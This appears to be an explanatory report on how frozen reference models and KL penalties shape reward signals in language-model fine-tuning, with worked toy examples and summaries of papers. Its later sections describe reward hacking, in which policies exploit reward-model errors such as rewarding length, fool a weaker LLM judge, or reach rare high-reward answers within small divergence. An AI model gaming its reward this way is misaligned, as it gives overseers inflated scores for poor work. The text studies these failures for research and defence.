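# Reward signals defined by a reference model in fine-tuning, and what happens when they are optimised

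## What is a reference model, and why is a frozen copy kept during fine-tuning?

A reference model is a copy of a language model that developers freeze while they train another copy. Both usually start from the same parameters. The frozen copy still gives the starting model's probabilities, so comparing the two shows how much more or less likely training has made any particular answer. Developers use this comparison in training, most often as a penalty for moving too far from the reference model. Other methods use it in place of the reward, the number that training tries to raise.

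These methods are used in fine-tuning, the further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. They share a few terms, mostly taken from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and gets a score for them.

### How a model assigns a probability to an answer

A language model takes in a text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce an answer, software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it draws the token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model gives the tokens of a three-token answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the answer has probability 0.1.

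Real answers run to hundreds of tokens, and the product soon becomes too small for a computer to handle comfortably. Practitioners work with logarithms instead, which turn the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $y_t$ is the answer's token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. The policy, $\pi$, is a reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible action a probability. In fine-tuning, the policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

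A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may not answer a question. Asked for the capital of France, for example, it might respond with more questions about capitals (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers usually correct this with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of those answers, token by token.

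Imitation of this kind provides no information about which of two decent answers is better. To get that information, developers collect preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the one that a person preferred. On these pairs they train a reward model, a separate network that gives any answer a score. The training treats the difference between two scores as the log odds that a person would choose the higher-scoring answer. People should therefore prefer that answer about 73% of the time when the gap is 1 point, and about 88% of the time when it is 2 points. The training loss depends only on these gaps, so adding 5 to every score would not change it, and the zero point is arbitrary. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) shifted the scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

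### One prompt, three answers

A toy example helps explain the remaining terms. In it, a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the most likely answer has the lowest reward and the least likely has the highest. A real prompt has too many possible answers to list, but with three, every quantity can be calculated by hand.

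The reference model's average reward is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. That average can serve as a baseline, and the advantage of an answer is how much better it is than the baseline for the same prompt: −0.5 for A, +0.5 for B and +1.5 for C. A policy-gradient update uses these numbers directly. The software samples answers from the policy, then changes the parameters so as to raise the log-probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its advantage, or to lower it where the advantage is negative:

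$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[A(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

$J$ is the expected reward, $A$ the advantage and $\nabla$ the gradient, the direction in parameter space that increases a quantity fastest. Raw rewards would also work in place of advantages, but the policy would learn only from samples of B or C, because A has reward 0 and would produce no update. With the baseline subtracted, sampling A lowers its probability. Lambert shows that a baseline that depends only on the prompt leaves the average update unchanged and makes individual updates less noisy.

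Suppose some rounds of this have moved the policy's probabilities to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The log ratio of an answer is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. All logarithms in this report are natural.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Advantage, against the reference average of 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
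| Policy probability after some training | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Log ratio | −0.69 | 0 | +1.39 |

The policy has halved the probability of A and quadrupled that of C. B has stayed where it was, so its log ratio is zero even though its advantage over the reference average is positive. The log ratio records what training did to an answer, and nothing in its definition makes that agree with what the answer deserved. (The advantage, for its part, depends on whose average is the baseline. The trained policy averages 1.1, and against that B comes out slightly below par.)

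Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so log ratios do too. Let C be the three-token answer from above, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, and suppose the policy now gives those tokens probabilities 0.8, 0.8 and 0.625. Training has raised the probabilities of the first and third tokens and left the second unchanged, so the token log ratios are 0.47, 0 and 0.92. They sum to 1.39, which is the log ratio for the whole answer.

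KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) condenses all this into one number per prompt. It is the average log ratio over answers drawn from the first of the two distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

In the toy case, the divergence is 0.3 × (−0.69) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 1.39, or about 0.35. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, although the log ratio of a single answer can be negative. Averaging over answers from the reference model instead, with the ratio inverted, gives about 0.28. Because the result depends on the order of the distributions, the divergence is not strictly a distance, though people in the field call it one. With real prompts the sum has too many terms to compute, so training code samples answers from the policy and averages their log ratios.

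### Where the frozen model sits

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines these parts, and later work treats the method in OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper as canonical. The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, some written by contractors and some taken from users of OpenAI's service. For another 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and the team split each ranking into preference pairs to train the reward model. In the last stage, on 31,000 prompts, the model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and a policy-gradient algorithm updated the model. The team also subtracted a penalty from each score, proportional to the log ratio between the probabilities that the model under training and the reference model gave the answer. The reference was the supervised model from which this stage of training had started.

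Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. This figure measures the effect of the whole pipeline, so it doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the reinforcement-learning stage as a loop of generation, assessment and training. The reference model is normally used in the assessment step, after the answer has been generated. The software feeds the finished text to the reference model and reads off the probability it gives to each token. This takes a single forward pass (one run of the network from input to output), whereas generation produces one token at a time.

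The reference model stays frozen, so it needs no backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass. It also doesn't need the extra memory that training requires. Engineers can store it at lower precision or move it to other machines. It still uses memory and compute, because it is usually as large as the policy and has to process every answer the policy samples.

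The classic set-up, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), runs four networks on the same hardware: the policy, the reward model, the reference model, and a value network that supplies the baseline by predicting the reward still to come. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the value network and instead compares several answers to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on preference pairs and uses only the policy and the reference model. A few descendants of DPO, including SimPO and ORPO, also drop the reference model.

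The standard reason for keeping the original model, given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a policy that maximises a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Lambert adds a reason particular to language models. A system that learns a video game often starts from random parameters and has no earlier abilities to lose, whereas a language model has abilities from its earlier training that optimising a narrow reward could erode. The copy is frozen because a reference model that changed along with the policy would give a small log ratio however much both had changed.

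Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations in 2026 still penalise divergence from a reference model, but that many developers turn the penalty off when training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

The reference model is usually the checkpoint (the saved parameters) from supervised fine-tuning, and the policy starts from that same checkpoint. When training runs in several rounds, a newer model can replace the reference between rounds. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), the first round used Alpaca-7B, a supervised model, as the reference, and the second round used the model produced by the first.

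### The old policy is a different model

PPO also compares the current policy with a second earlier model, which is easy to confuse with the reference model. The algorithm collects a batch of answers from the current policy and, to save effort, takes several gradient steps on that batch. After the first step, the policy differs slightly from the model that wrote the answers. PPO corrects for this with the ratio of the current policy's probability to that of the "old policy", the version that generated the batch. Lambert gives one to four as the usual number of steps, after which the software replaces the old policy with the current one and collects a new batch.

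This ratio therefore starts at 1 for each new batch. PPO also clips it, typically to the range from 0.8 to 1.2. Once a token with a positive advantage has become more than 20% more likely than it was under the old policy, it stops contributing to the update. Clipping is meant to prevent large changes within a batch, but it does little to limit the total change over many batches. In the toy case, if each batch raised the probability of C by the full 20%, eight batches would take it from 0.1 to 0.43. The ratio to the old policy would never have exceeded 1.2, but the ratio to the reference model would have reached 4.3.

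Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026) draw the same distinction in *OR Else* between the reference, which anchors training to the initial model, and the old policy, which generates the current batch and defines the local ratio. They add that clipping does not strictly limit even a single step, since it only removes the incentive to go further. When developers take one gradient step per batch, as they often do with language models, the ratio is still 1 at the update, so clipping has no effect. Any restraint then has to come from the penalty against the reference model.

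Part of the confusion probably comes from the code. The version of PPO that Rane and colleagues use computes the penalty on each token from the log-probability under the old policy minus the log-probability under the reference model. Both are earlier versions of the model being trained, but the old policy is one batch old and the reference model dates from before the reinforcement learning began.

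### Four ways into the training signal

A trainer can use a frozen model to penalise the policy by subtracting a multiple of the log ratio from the reward. Methods such as DPO instead use the scaled log ratio, with the frozen model's probability in the denominator, as an implicit reward for each answer, so they need no separate reward model. A trainer can also sample baseline answers from the frozen model and credit the policy only for reward above theirs. Finally, the frozen model can be a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, and the log ratio between the trained model and that checkpoint can be used to estimate the advantage of a single token or step.

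## How does a KL penalty make the reference model part of the reward?

In KL-penalised training, the policy gains the reward of its answers and pays for its divergence from the reference model. For a prompt $x$, training tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $r$ is the reward and β is a positive number that developers choose to set the price of divergence. The KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's own answers, so both terms fit inside one average:

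$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

An ordinary policy-gradient algorithm can maximise the bracketed expression as a reward. It differs from other rewards only in that it changes during training, because it includes the policy's own probability. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used this form to train GPT-2 on human judgements.

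The partly trained policy from the toy case gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. With β = 1, the penalty changes their rewards from 0, 1 and 2 to 0.69, 1 and 0.61. C has the highest raw reward but the lowest penalised reward, because the policy has already quadrupled C's probability. The average penalised reward under the policy is 0.75, so the next update would raise B's probability and lower the other two.

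An answer's log ratio is the sum of its tokens' log ratios, so training code can apply the penalty token by token. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, training code usually adds the reward model's score at the end of the answer and gives each token its own penalty. The three tokens of C had log ratios of 0.47, 0 and 0.92. At β = 1 their rewards are therefore −0.47, 0 and 2 − 0.92 = 1.08, which again sum to 0.61.

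The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's text, then used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. They also found that runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different divergences. For some experiments, they set a target divergence instead and automatically raised β whenever the policy exceeded it. Their target for cheerful story continuations was 10 over 24 tokens. At that divergence, the policy's own continuations are about 22,000 times likelier, in geometric average, under the policy than under the original model.

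### Two rewards inside the penalty

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference, so the penalty splits into two terms:

$$-\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

The likelihood term, $\beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, rewards text to which the reference model assigns high probability. The other term, averaged over the policy's answers, is β times the policy's entropy, which measures how spread out its distribution is. This term rewards variety, because entropy is zero for a policy that always gives the same answer and, with three possible answers, is highest when all are equally likely.

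Suppose the reference model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so their log-probabilities are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. If a developer keeps only the likelihood term and there is no other reward, the policy with the highest average reward always answers A. Adding the entropy bonus back restores the full KL penalty, which is zero only when the policy gives the three answers the same probabilities as the reference model.

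The entropy bonus also fails on its own. With the original rewards, β = 1 and no likelihood term, the best policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, regardless of their probabilities under the reference model. This is harmless with three answers, but in real text a random string of tokens would have the same weight as a fluent sentence before rewards are counted, and there are vastly more random strings.

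In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) ran into the first of these problems with small recurrent networks that generated melodies and descriptions of molecules. They trained a network on data, kept a fixed copy, and added the copy's log-probability for each note to a reward based on rules of music theory. The resulting policy was deterministic, choosing a single best note in every situation, so they had to add randomness when generating. They then turned to KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent is penalised for deviating from a prior policy, which supplied the missing entropy term.

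Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from that work. They valued it as an entropy bonus and hoped it would keep the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. The next section examines whether it does. For story continuations, the penalty was also part of the task definition. Labellers judged only the style, and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic, so the reference model in effect supplied that part of the reward.

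### The optimum in closed form

We can derive the policy that maximises the penalised objective without training anything. The derivation below follows Tan and Hong (2025), *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*. It considers a single prompt, so we drop $x$ from the notation.

Start by writing the reward as a logarithm, $r(y) = \beta \log \exp(r(y)/\beta)$, and move it inside the log ratio:

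$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)}$$

This is almost a KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator don't sum to 1. Call their sum $Z$ and divide by it to get a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta), \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$$

Substituting this back gives

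$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The term $\beta \log Z$ does not depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum and $\beta \log Z$ is its score. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of states and notes that the result was known from older literature that treats control as an inference problem.

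In the toy case at β = 1, multiplying the reference probabilities by $e^0$, $e^1$ and $e^2$ gives 0.6, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing these by their sum, 2.15, gives probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. At β = 0.25 the multipliers are 1, 55 and 2,981, and nearly all the probability goes to C.

| β | A | B | C | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.002 |
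| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.94 | 2.02 |

At β = 1, the most likely answer is B, even though C's reward is one point higher. The reference model assigns B three times the probability of C, and the extra point multiplies the odds of C over B by only 2.7. At β = 0.25, the same point multiplies them by 55, so C becomes more likely than B.

The partly trained policy from earlier has a higher average reward (1.10) than the β = 1 optimum, but its divergence is also larger, 0.35 against 0.30, so its reward after the penalty is lower, 0.753 against 0.767. Further training would lower its average reward slightly, which is correct under this objective.

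### Reading the reward back from the policy

Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x)$$

The left-hand side is the implicit reward. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the soft value of the prompt, which is β times the log of the reference model's average of $\exp(r/\beta)$. In the toy case at β = 1, it is 0.77, and the log ratios are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, which are the rewards minus 0.77. At β = 0.25, the log ratios are −5.75, −1.75 and 2.25. Multiplying them by β gives −1.44, −0.44 and 0.56, which are the rewards minus 1.44.

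The soft value acts as a baseline. It approaches the reference model's average reward, 0.5, when β is very large, and the best available reward, 2, when β is very small. Training settles at the optimum because every answer's reward minus its penalty equals the soft value there, so no answer has an advantage over any other.

Log ratios from different prompts are not comparable, because the soft value depends on the prompt. A second prompt might have the same three rewards but reference probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so that the reference model already favours C. The soft value at β = 1 is then 1.68. C still has a reward of 2, but its log ratio is 0.32, compared with 1.23 on the first prompt, because fine-tuning had to raise its probability less. Within one prompt the soft value is constant, so it cancels, and differences between log ratios recover differences in reward. Preference pairs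 depend only on these differences, so the missing constant does not affect them.

The inversion also requires the policy to be the exact optimum. Ziegler and colleagues tested how close training gets to it on a task where a known sentiment classifier supplied the reward. They estimated the best achievable reward by sampling many continuations from the original model and reweighting them by $\exp(r/\beta)$. A significant gap remained after 2 million training continuations, the number used in their main experiments, though longer training largely closed it. Inverting a partly trained policy gives distorted rewards. In the toy example, it puts B 0.69 above A and C 1.39 above B, when both gaps should be 1.

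Using the wrong reference model is a worse mistake. If someone computes log ratios for the β = 1 optimum against a model that gives all three answers equal probability, they get −0.18, 0.13 and 0.03, and B now appears to be the best answer.

Finally, the reference model has to give every answer some probability. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) explicitly assumes this for a version of the objective whose reference is the checkpoint that generated the data. An answer with reference probability zero also has probability zero in $\pi^*$, however high its reward. Language models rarely assign an exact zero, but in practice training never tries an answer that the reference model would produce once in a billion billion samples, so that answer's log ratio is little evidence of its reward.

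The inversion can be computed whether or not these conditions hold. For any two models with full support, it returns a reward that would make one the optimum relative to the other, even if nobody intended that reward.

### The reference model as a prior

The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which the posterior is the prior multiplied by the likelihood of the evidence, then normalised. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the reference model as the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the likelihood of the evidence, and the optimum as the posterior. Training with the penalty is then variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching a family of distributions for the member with the smallest KL divergence from it.

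For example, if the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and β = 1, the best policy is the reference model conditioned on being inoffensive. The probability it gives each text is proportional to the reference model's probability for that text multiplied by the probability that the text is inoffensive.

The toy case works the same way once we subtract 2 from every reward, which leaves the optimum unchanged and makes $\exp(r)$ a valid probability. The reference model writes answers, and a filter accepts A with probability 0.14, B with probability 0.37 and C always. The accepted answers are then A, B and C in proportions 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. A developer willing to discard about 71% of samples could therefore sample from the β = 1 optimum without any training. Korbak and colleagues describe this kind of filtering as the sampling-based counterpart of KL-penalised training.

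"RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference" argues that the penalty is needed even with perfect exploration and a reward that captures human preferences exactly. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer, a failure called distribution collapse. A model that always gives the same answer has lost its diversity and can no longer indicate its own uncertainty.

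They also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework. They credit the divergence for the success, because maximising reward without the KL term leads to degenerate text, while some divergence-minimising methods that are not reinforcement learning get comparable results. The question can't be settled mathematically, since the two descriptions are equivalent and share an optimum. The Bayesian reading does clearly separate choosing the wrong target distribution from failing to reach the right one. They concede that it gives little guidance on how to choose β and does not explain why reward is observed to grow roughly with the square root of the divergence during training.

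β fits awkwardly into the Bayesian interpretation because an ordinary Bayesian update counts evidence once. Setting β = 0.25 raises $\exp(r)$ to the fourth power, as though the same evidence were counted four times. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) fairly describes a strong penalty as a modest update on the reward, but Bayes' rule doesn't determine how modest the update should be.

### In the reward or in the loss

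Training code can only estimate the KL divergence from samples, and three single-sample estimators are common, known as $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ after an informal note by John Schulman. Writing $\rho$ for $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$, the inverse of the probability ratio used above, they are

$$k_1 = -\log \rho, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log \rho)^2, \qquad k_3 = \rho - 1 - \log \rho$$

The first is simply the log ratio. For the partly trained toy policy, whose true divergence is 0.35, they come out as follows.

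| | A | B | C | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | −0.69 | 0 | 1.39 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| $k_2$ | 0.24 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| $k_3$ | 0.31 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

$k_3$ looks like the best estimator for measuring the KL divergence because it is unbiased, never negative, and much less noisy than $k_1$. But training follows the gradient of the divergence, and differentiating an unbiased estimator can give a biased estimate of that gradient.

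The divergence depends on the policy through which answers it samples and through the log ratio of each sampled answer, so the full gradient has two parts. When code puts the penalty in the reward, as PPO normally does, it treats the estimate of the divergence as a fixed number and adjusts the probability of the sampled answer accordingly. This captures only the part from sampling. When code puts the penalty in the loss, it differentiates the estimate itself, which captures only the part from the log ratio. GRPO made this second method popular, with $k_3$ as the estimator.

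Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out what each estimator does in the loss. The gradient of $k_1$ averages to zero, so the "penalty" adds noise and no restraint. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) treats $k_1$ as a reward for this reason. The gradient of $k_2$ is correct, even though its value is biased. The gradient of $k_3$ belongs to the opposite divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which also pulls the policy towards the reference model but with a different force. (Tang and Munos call this one "reverse" KL. Most other papers call it "forward".)

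These results treat an answer as a single draw. In a real answer, each token also affects which tokens follow and what penalties they incur. A penalty in the reward can account for this effect, because the policy gradient credits each token with the rewards that follow it. A loss computed token by token omits the effect, and Tang and Munos show that even $k_2$ then gives only part of the gradient.

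In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested four of the combinations on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained both models on mathematics problems with checkable answers, with β from 0.05 to 1, and always updated on fresh samples from the current policy.

| Estimator and place | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | Correct | Stable |
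| $k_1$ in the loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
| $k_3$ in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| $k_3$ in the loss | That of the opposite divergence | Stable |

Shah and colleagues suggest that bias and variance caused the collapse with $k_3$ in the reward. The toy case offers a more concrete mechanism. Suppose training has cut the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.1, raised C to 0.6 and left B unchanged. With $k_1$, the penalty on A is −1.79, which acts as a bonus and pushes A's probability back up. With $k_3$, the penalty on A is +3.21, far above the average of 0.90, so the update lowers A's probability further and makes the next penalty larger.

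Of the two stable options, $k_1$ in the reward gave higher accuracy for both models. At β = 0.05, Qwen's accuracy was on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences. However, the two set-ups penalise different divergences, so the same β doesn't necessarily restrain the model equally. Lower values of β also gave higher scores in both set-ups, so some of the gap may come from differences in how strongly the penalties restrained the model.

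GRPO often takes several gradient steps on stale samples, meaning answers generated by the old policy. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that GRPO's penalty term leaves out the ratio of the current policy's probabilities to the old policy's, which would correct for this. Their corrected method scored up to 6 percentage points higher than a rival algorithm on competition mathematics, but it also changes the clipping and periodically replaces the reference model, so the result can't be credited to the corrected penalty. When Shah and colleagues trained on stale samples, none of their four combinations had a correct gradient, yet the same two remained stable, including in some cases where training without a penalty was unstable.

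The choice of estimator also determines whether the implicit reward is reliable. Tang and Munos give the optimum for the opposite divergence as $\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/(\lambda - r(y))$, where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the toy case at β = 1, this gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.27, 0.25 and 0.48, compared with 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 under the usual penalty. The log ratios still rank the answers correctly, but B's is 0.60 above A's and C's is 1.76 above B's. For answers of many tokens, a token-by-token $k_3$ loss doesn't correspond to any standard divergence between distributions over whole answers, so this formula doesn't apply either. Therefore, even at convergence, the log ratios of a model trained with GRPO's usual penalty don't equal its rewards minus a constant.

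## Does staying close to the reference model prevent reward hacking?

Developers use the KL penalty mainly to protect against reward hacking. Training maximises a proxy reward, a measured stand-in for the quality people want. A policy hacks the proxy when it gains reward by exploiting the proxy's errors.

The penalty for moving away from the reference model is meant to keep the policy writing answers that the reward model can score reliably. Developers usually train the reward model on preference pairs collected from the starting model's own answers. As training changes the policy, its answers look less like those pairs, and the scores become less reliable. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the preference data, the reward model may simply reward length, and the policy can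 then keep adding text long after it has stopped helping. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call the penalty the most common solution to this problem, but add that it also limits how much the policy can learn.

Suppose the rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C in the toy case are proxy rewards. The proxy is right about A and B, but C is a hack with a true quality of 0. The average true quality is then the probability of B.

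| | Reference | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average proxy reward | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.06 | 1.94 |
| Average true quality | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.002 | 0.30 | 2.02 |

As the penalty weight β falls, the proxy reward keeps rising, while true quality rises a little and then collapses. This pattern is called over-optimisation. A moderate penalty gives the best result here, but the proxy reward alone is not enough to identify which β is moderate. Over-optimisation also occurs in DPO, and a policy can hack a log ratio too when trainers use it as the reward.

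Measuring a policy's divergence from the reference model doesn't reveal reward hacking either. At a divergence of 0.30, some policies have an average true quality as low as 0.01 and others as high as 0.68. The proxy reward still determines how the policy changes within the distance the penalty allows.

### What a limit on divergence rules out

A limit on divergence does guarantee something about rare behaviour. If the reference model shows some behaviour with probability $q$ and the policy shows it with probability $p$, then

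$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \ge p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Solving for $p$ gives the highest probability that the behaviour can reach within a given budget. The budget is in nats because the logarithms are natural.

| Probability under the reference model | Ceiling at 1 nat | Ceiling at 10 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 36% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 10% | 76% |
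| 1 in a trillion | 4% | 39% |

A KL divergence of ten nats is realistic, since Ziegler and colleagues set it as their target for 24 tokens of story. Within that limit, a policy could usually do something that the reference model does once in a million answers. These are upper bounds, not predictions, but they are much looser than "staying close" suggests.

Limiting other distances from the reference model can work less well than limiting KL divergence. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that under a limit on total variation distance, which compares probabilities by subtraction, the best policy raises the probability only of actions that maximise the proxy reward. KL divergence compares probabilities by ratio, so any action with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability as long as the divergence is finite.

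### Over-optimisation against a gold reward model

Measuring over-optimisation requires knowing the true quality of a great many answers, and human judgements are expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work and treated its score as the true quality. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels, optimised GPT-3-family policies against the proxies, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

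They optimised the proxy score in two ways, reinforcement learning with PPO and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the original model, without training it further, and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its divergence from the original model is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000.

With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two curves fitted the gold score:

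$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta' d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta' \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta'$ differ between the two methods and are unrelated to the penalty weight β. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta'$ measures how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta'$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence at the peak. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the divergence at its peak. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula is less certain, and the team notes that it probably fails near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

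Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta'$, so the gold score fell more slowly. More preference data generally helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

All those runs had a KL penalty of zero. In a separate set with varying penalties, the gold score depended only on the divergence the policy had reached. A higher penalty coefficient made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping the run early would have done. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence without raising the gold score, so the gap between the two was wider than with no penalty.

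Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to other training settings. PPO also slows the policy's movement by comparing it with the old policy, so even the runs with no penalty were somewhat restrained. If the penalty is equivalent to early stopping, it can help only a developer who knows roughly where true quality peaks, and finding that peak requires some way to measure true quality.

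*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result. Researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B against a judge built from Qwen3-14B that scored answers without reasoning first, then had a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, judge the results. The policies hacked the weaker judge to a similar degree at every penalty weight tested (0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1).

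The 2022 experiments also show that divergence is a poor measure of how much a proxy has been optimised. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, yet plots of gold score against proxy score looked similar for the two methods. Some changes to a policy, such as a new choice of synonyms, add divergence without affecting either score. A small, targeted change can alter behaviour a lot while adding little divergence.

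### Rare answers with enormous rewards

*Catastrophic Goodhart* by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examines how little a model may have to move from the reference model to hack its reward. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper treats the proxy reward of an answer as its true quality plus an error, and the result depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, the probability of a value above $t$ falls at least as fast as some exponential in $t$. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, it falls more slowly than every exponential.

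Take a reference model whose answers have heavy-tailed proxy rewards. For any target reward and any divergence above zero, Kwa and colleagues prove that some policy beats the target while staying within that divergence. The construction picks a high threshold $t$ and raises the total probability of answers with rewards above $t$ to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. Those answers are each worth more than $t$, so the average reward rises by about $c$ or more. The cost in divergence is at most about

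$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{\Pr(\text{reward} > t)}$$

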